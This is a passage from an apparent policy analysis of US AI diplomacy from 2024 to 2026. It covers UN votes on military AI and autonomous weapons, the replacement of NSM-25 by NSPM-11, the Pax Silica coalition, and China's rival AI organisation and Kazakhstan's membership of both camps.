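The nuclear vote is weaker evidence of a change under Trump, because Britain and France also voted against the resolution, which Mexico had introduced, and no state with nuclear weapons supported it. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which covers much more than the decision to fire. A government could vote against that and still hold to the narrower statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

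American opposition did not reduce support for these resolutions much. The Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons received 166 votes in December 2024, according to the United Nations, and 164 a year later. It received 163 at the next vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On military AI, support in the First Committee grew from 166 votes in November 2025 to 171 on 30 October 2026, when the committee approved the third version of the South Korean and Dutch text. This version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to Nguyen (2026), *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, published on the South Korean government's website.

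The United States was most isolated over the scientific panel, a body of 40 experts who will assess AI's risks and its economic and social effects. On 12 February 2026, only Paraguay joined it in voting against the experts' appointment. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

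By November 2026 Washington and its allies were voting together again, this time against a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in civilian AI and development. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said it stressed the need to stop a few companies and countries from monopolising the technology, according to a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

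EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the opponents had different objections. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. So the allies were defending the UN's existing work on AI, including the panel they had voted for in February, and had not adopted the American view that the UN should stay out of AI. Even some developing countries had doubts. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI.

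### The American case against UN governance

The administration gave its fullest reasons after the committee vote on military AI in November 2025. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American "warfighters". It called any attempt to settle AI's future in that forum "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and warned that it would hold back innovation. The delegation also said the United States did not need the help, because its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI, and remained the "gold standard". In the debate on the scientific panel, Lovelace added that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and impose their own vision of surveillance.

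Resolution 80/58 contained no controls. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it mandated an informal three-day exchange of views in Geneva, followed by a factual summary. The United States objected to where such talks might lead, and that worry had some basis. Just Security, which favours international rules, said the Geneva meeting was probably preparing the way for a formal working group, and noted that states can adopt binding instruments more easily through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

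The sovereignty argument explains less about the administration's other decisions. The delegation said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", but the United States also declined to sign at REAIM, which is outside the UN and produces non-binding texts. The Political Declaration was also outside the UN, and the United States had written it, drawing on the same Pentagon policies that the delegation now cited with pride. An administration that objected only to UN control could have kept the Declaration going.

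The Geneva exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants heard about the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Participants did not agree on any of the proposals, and Russia rejected binding measures outright, but most participants wanted to keep talking. South Korea's ambassador asked governments to consider follow-up steps for the autumn, when the First Committee approved the structured dialogue.

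The United States still has some ties to UN work on AI. In the summer of 2026, UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped fund it (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The centre does research, hosts discussions and is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. It has no power over any country's armed forces, so funding it is consistent with the US position.

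### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

US policy on autonomous weapons changed less than the UN votes suggest, since the Biden administration had also opposed a binding treaty. Experts have long discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In early September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to start that year, and Austria, Brazil and five other countries formally proposed negotiations on a rulebook before a conference in November.

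The UN conference on "killer robots" ended in the early hours of 21 November with governments agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed a stronger step, negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the result, which leaves open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners said governments had put off the decision for another two years.

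This outcome may also affect the wider talks on military AI. In February, Just Security predicted that a weak mandate in Geneva would bring loud calls to negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly instead. It argued that if governments do that, they are unlikely to start a second formal process on the rest of military AI, such as targeting aids and intelligence analysis. The Political Declaration covered those uses, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly leave them out.

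### Whether middle powers can carry on

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue for carrying on without the United States. They say armed forces mainly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively, while diplomats at the UN mainly discuss restrictions. REAIM brought the two groups together. Without that link, they expect diplomats to write rules that no longer fit the technology, and armed forces to deploy AI under haphazard national policies, or none, with no chance to learn from one another's mistakes.

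They think middle powers can keep REAIM going because middle powers started it. The Netherlands hosted the first summit, South Korea and Singapore the second, and Spain the third. They suggest that REAIM take over some of the practical help that the Political Declaration used to offer defence ministries, and that its members stop worrying about how far the United States and China take part. They think it would be a mistake to wait for American policy to settle.

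Just Security agrees that REAIM can fill the gap on practical questions but is more pessimistic about global norms, because no major military power is strongly engaged and it thinks China is unlikely to step forward. Much of the world's AI technology also comes from the United States.

Both views are plausible because they concern different tasks. Spain or South Korea can teach another country's officers to test a system without Washington's permission. But the Declaration also committed the United States, the country with the most advanced military AI, to a set of practices in front of its allies, and no middle power can replace that commitment. Middle powers can evidently keep the discussion going, but they have had more trouble getting one another to sign on to specific principles. In 2026, 171 states voted for more dialogue in the First Committee, while 35 endorsed the principles in A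 Coruña.

### The G7 Code, the institutes and the AI summits

The civilian agreements lasted better, partly because they depended less on American diplomats. The G7 Code of Conduct gained a reporting scheme in February 2025, when the OECD invited developers to answer a common questionnaire on how they apply it. In April the OECD published the first answers, from 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Taking part is voluntary and the OECD does not check the answers, but readers can now compare what companies say about their handling of risk more easily than before. The G7 leaders themselves moved on to other subjects. Their statement on AI at the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, was mostly about helping governments and small firms adopt AI, and about its demand for energy.

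On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its international role. Under Biden, officials had presented the institute's work with its foreign counterparts as a way to agree on common standards. Lutnick told it to guard against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American technology. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February.

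The institute network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain took on coordinating it. The new name drops "safety" and describes what the members were already doing. Their third joint test, in July 2025, examined whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud or cyberattacks. Measurement is easier for the Trump administration to accept than governance, because a shared test method leaves each government free to decide what to do with the results.

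The summits that began at Bletchley Park moved away from safety in the same period. In Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government, whose complaint was almost the opposite of Vance's, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

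A year later, in February 2026, the United States did sign the declaration at the New Delhi summit, little more than a week after it voted against the scientific panel. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China. It was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He instead offered the other governments American technology through an export programme.

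## The replacement of NSM-25 and the rival coalitions of 2026

The export programme that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi came from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan described AI as a race for global dominance and devoted the last of its three parts to diplomacy and security. It directed the Commerce Department to assemble complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, for any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also directed diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write rules and standards for AI. The plan said that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others had produced burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. NSM-25 had directed the State Department to promote one of these codes, which the G7 had written with American support.

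Sullivan had already argued in October 2024 for selling AI to friendly countries before they came to depend on China. He thought safety standards would help make American systems attractive, whereas the Action Plan presented international rules mainly as an obstacle.

By early 2026 the offer had grown to include financing through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and the government's development finance agency, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help other countries use AI in public services, according to the Atlantic Council. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts global governance, which the administration rejected, with "real AI sovereignty". On this view, a country gains control over AI by running capable systems at home, without waiting for an international body to agree on rules. But the systems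 on offer ran on American chips, and Washington could still refuse to license further shipments.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound refined into silicon. Seven countries, including Japan, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, signed its declaration in Washington (The Korea Times, 2025). It had nine signatories by early 2026, when Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who launched it, spoke about it at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

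The largest expansion came at a second summit on 25 and 26 June. Ten new members joined, bringing the total to 24, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), four were European (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU), and the tenth was Kazakhstan. Italy became the 25th signatory in July.

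The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and non-binding. Its signatories encourage one another to form partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and advanced models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology and respond to dumping and overcapacity. The text does not name China, but dumping and overcapacity are common Western complaints about Chinese industry. In return, the signatories will "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. The declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security but does not cover testing, human rights or military use.

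Pax Silica's membership follows the supply chain more closely than any shared view of AI governance. Its members include Panama, which has ports, and Kazakhstan, which has minerals. Singapore was a member from the start, although Biden's diffusion rule had left it in the middle group of chip buyers. Canada had been on the rule's favoured list and had helped lead the Political Declaration's working groups, but it was still not a member after the June summit.

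### NSPM-11 compared with NSM-25

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three weeks before that summit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars" for the national security agencies. They should adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source systems to their needs, assure themselves that the systems are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders and agency heads accountable for their use. On dealings with other countries, the two memoranda compare as follows:

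| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim abroad | A shared framework for governing AI | None stated |
| State Department's task | Strategy on international norms, within 120 days | Strategy for engaging allies on foreign AI threats and sharing intelligence findings, no deadline |
| Foreign AI governance | Something to build with partners, including through the UN and G7 | Something for intelligence agencies to study where it threatens US interests |
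| Joint development with allies | Pentagon study of whether it was feasible | None |
| Testing of advanced models | Led by the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute | Methods written by the security agencies |
| China | Not named; "competitors" | Not named; "adversaries and strategic competitors" |

Section 4(e) contains the only order on allies. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to US security or competitiveness. The State Department must then work out how to engage allies and partners on these threats, sharing the findings "as appropriate". Trump did not say whose policies he meant. The wording covers Chinese surveillance standards, but an ally's regulation of American AI companies could also count as a threat to competitiveness.

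NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department, the US mission to the UN or USAID, all of which had worked on the norms strategy under NSM-25, at least on paper. The administration had already dismantled USAID, so Commerce's absence is more significant. Its testing centre, CAISI, was the American member of the institute network. An executive order that Trump had signed three days earlier, on government access to advanced models before release, gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and Brookings notes that CAISI's parent body had only a consultative role. CAISI still had work to share with foreign institutes, since in May it had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

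Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not list the guidance, but it presumably includes the accompanying framework, with its orders on the Political Declaration and nuclear weapons. If he rescinded the framework too, the Declaration lost its force as an order to American troops. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and other American policies may cover the subject.

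In its *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the White House justified replacing NSM-25 by saying it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single vendors, neither of which concerned allies. The complaint about vendors followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The fact sheet points to the Action Plan for "international AI diplomacy". Trump seems to have dropped the third objective because he had already set out his foreign policy on AI elsewhere and wanted a memorandum about buying and using the technology.

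In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the change in separate commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies, because both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. But he doubted that people would trust Trump's White House to carry out such a policy. Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, noted that Biden's approach had relied on a civilian body for testing and "pressed for shared international norms", while Trump's brought testing inside the security agencies.

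Others disagreed about how much of the earlier caution NSPM-11 kept. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), considered it more cautious than the Action Plan because it requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

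Horowitz is right about continuity in American practice. NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their systems and be able to correct failures, which is close to what the Political Declaration recommends. An American officer might notice little difference. But the rules were now purely domestic, so an allied government could no longer point to a shared text and ask whether the United States was following it.

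### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit, the United States and 34 others also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation", joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and cross-border investment. The signatories would explore exporting AI technology together. They describe entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as their shared values. The statement refers to "secure and trusted" AI but, unlike the American-led UN resolution of 2024, lists no safety measures.

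Helberg presented the coalition as a flexible "two-way street" in which members could help set priorities. He wanted "tangible projects" and described three to IANS (*AI security*, 2026): a curriculum in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University, an economic security zone in the Philippines, and a $50 million package for an AI logistics platform in Panama. The platform would track where chips and minerals came from and speed them through customs. If the pilot works in Panama's ports, the State Department plans to extend it to other members.

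Helberg defined the dangers of AI narrowly. According to The National (2026), he said at the summit that the administration viewed danger "in a practical way", as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He said it had therefore managed the release of the most advanced American models carefully, to keep friends and partners from being attacked.

At a Brookings dialogue in July, participants reported that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to leading American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 out of caution. Gertz had raised the same problem of trust over chips in 2024.

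### China's organisation and the August letter

China published its own global plan for AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after the American plan. Just Security thought the American plan would affect policy more directly, and read the Chinese one mainly as a sign of where Beijing was heading. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organization will be based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted it as a way for countries to share in AI.

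Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese assessment, credits the meeting with helping to make the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. Any such change did not slow the competition for partners. Washington held its Pax Silica summit six weeks after the visit, and the signing in Shanghai came three weeks after that.

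In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity statement (Reuters' story ran in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. Under the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment that a country cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), countries that refused to choose would lose access to investment opportunities reserved for members.

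The declaration does not require members to stay out of other organisations, and nor does the AI Opportunity statement, which was the only text many recipients had signed. The State Department was therefore proposing to add an obligation to texts that governments had already signed. The proposal was also a change from 2024, when Washington and Beijing co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions.

It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and officials declined to comment on what they called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy said that politicising technology would stifle progress in AI.

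Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June, and his government signed the Chinese-led agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the conference in Shanghai and said there that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, attributes the decision to join both to Kazakhstan's needs. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government wants to export AI too. Both national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a US export licence. An American developer is involved in a planned $10 billion data centre project. The two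 main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. China also supplies parts of the system, and China's organisation offered Kazakhstan a say in the rules.

RUSI found that in late October Kazakhstan was still in both groups despite the threat, and was still the only country in both. Four days after the Reuters story, the heads of the Chinese and Kazakh academies of sciences agreed in Beijing to expand cooperation on AI. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Uzbekistan was also pushing back. Tokayev told China's state news agency that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", though The Times of Central Asia found no established link between his remark and the letter.

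### Why developing countries listen to China

One explanation for China's appeal is that Western governments left most of the world out of their AI initiatives. In September 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 states, mostly developing countries, had joined none of them, and that only the G7 members had joined all seven.

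The timing supports this explanation. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity in 2024, while the United States was still leading its own efforts. Trump's later withdrawal cannot have caused either. But the count somewhat overstates the exclusion, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration and because the count leaves out the UN, where every member could take part in adopting the American and Chinese resolutions.

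The other explanation is that the United States has stopped competing to set norms. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing gains goodwill in developing countries by showing up, even if its engagement is more performance than substance. They expect this to help Chinese companies sell their models and to raise costs for American ones. They also warn that Chinese standards carry political content. For example, a safety benchmark from a government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. They want Washington to join multilateral talks and shape them.

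American absence probably matters most at the UN, as the vote on the scientific panel showed. It explains less about why countries join the World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings dialogue noted that few African countries had joined, although many of the 118 excluded states must have been African. If exclusion or American withdrawal were enough to make governments join, more of these states would have done so. Kazakhstan joined even though the United States had welcomed it into Pax Silica three weeks earlier.

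Affordable technology may be the larger attraction. In consultations for the UN's global dialogue on AI, governments ranked help building capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. Some participants at Brookings suggested that China had delivered such help more through openly available models than through diplomatic commitments. Governments can download these models without joining a coalition. That advantage might not last. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

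### Whether supply chains bind partners more firmly

A defender of the new American approach can argue that the old declarations bound nobody, whereas a country whose data centres run on American chips has to consider Washington's wishes whenever it needs more. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* summarises a report that makes this case. AI chips need replacing every few years, so their buyers remain dependent on the United States and its partners. The report cites G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that removed equipment from China's Huawei as it moved closer to Washington.

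The G42 case is good evidence that access to chips can change what a partner does. No one has shown the same for the Political Declaration. But the pressure comes from US export controls, which predate Pax Silica, and it works less well on a country that can withhold something Washington wants. According to the report, if the coalition expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose the minerals for which Washington had recruited the country.

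In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics find the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Participants in the Brookings dialogue were less sure what it had to offer, since it had no public roadmap. In its first call for proposals, in July, the State Department anticipated three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, far less than the $10 billion planned for Kazakhstan's data centres alone.

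In November 2026, nine governments went further and reached an accord on protecting AI technology. The accord appears to be the San Francisco Declaration. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) reports that India signed the declaration with the United States and others under Pax Silica. Nine is far fewer than the coalition's 25 signatories, which suggests that many members wanted the investment more than new duties to guard technology.

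Even a coalition with tight control over its members would bind them on a different matter from NSM-25's third objective. Chip supplies can influence which country's equipment a government buys and who it allows to access that equipment. Washington could also use chip supplies to make partners test their military AI or keep a human in charge of it, but neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement includes either provision.
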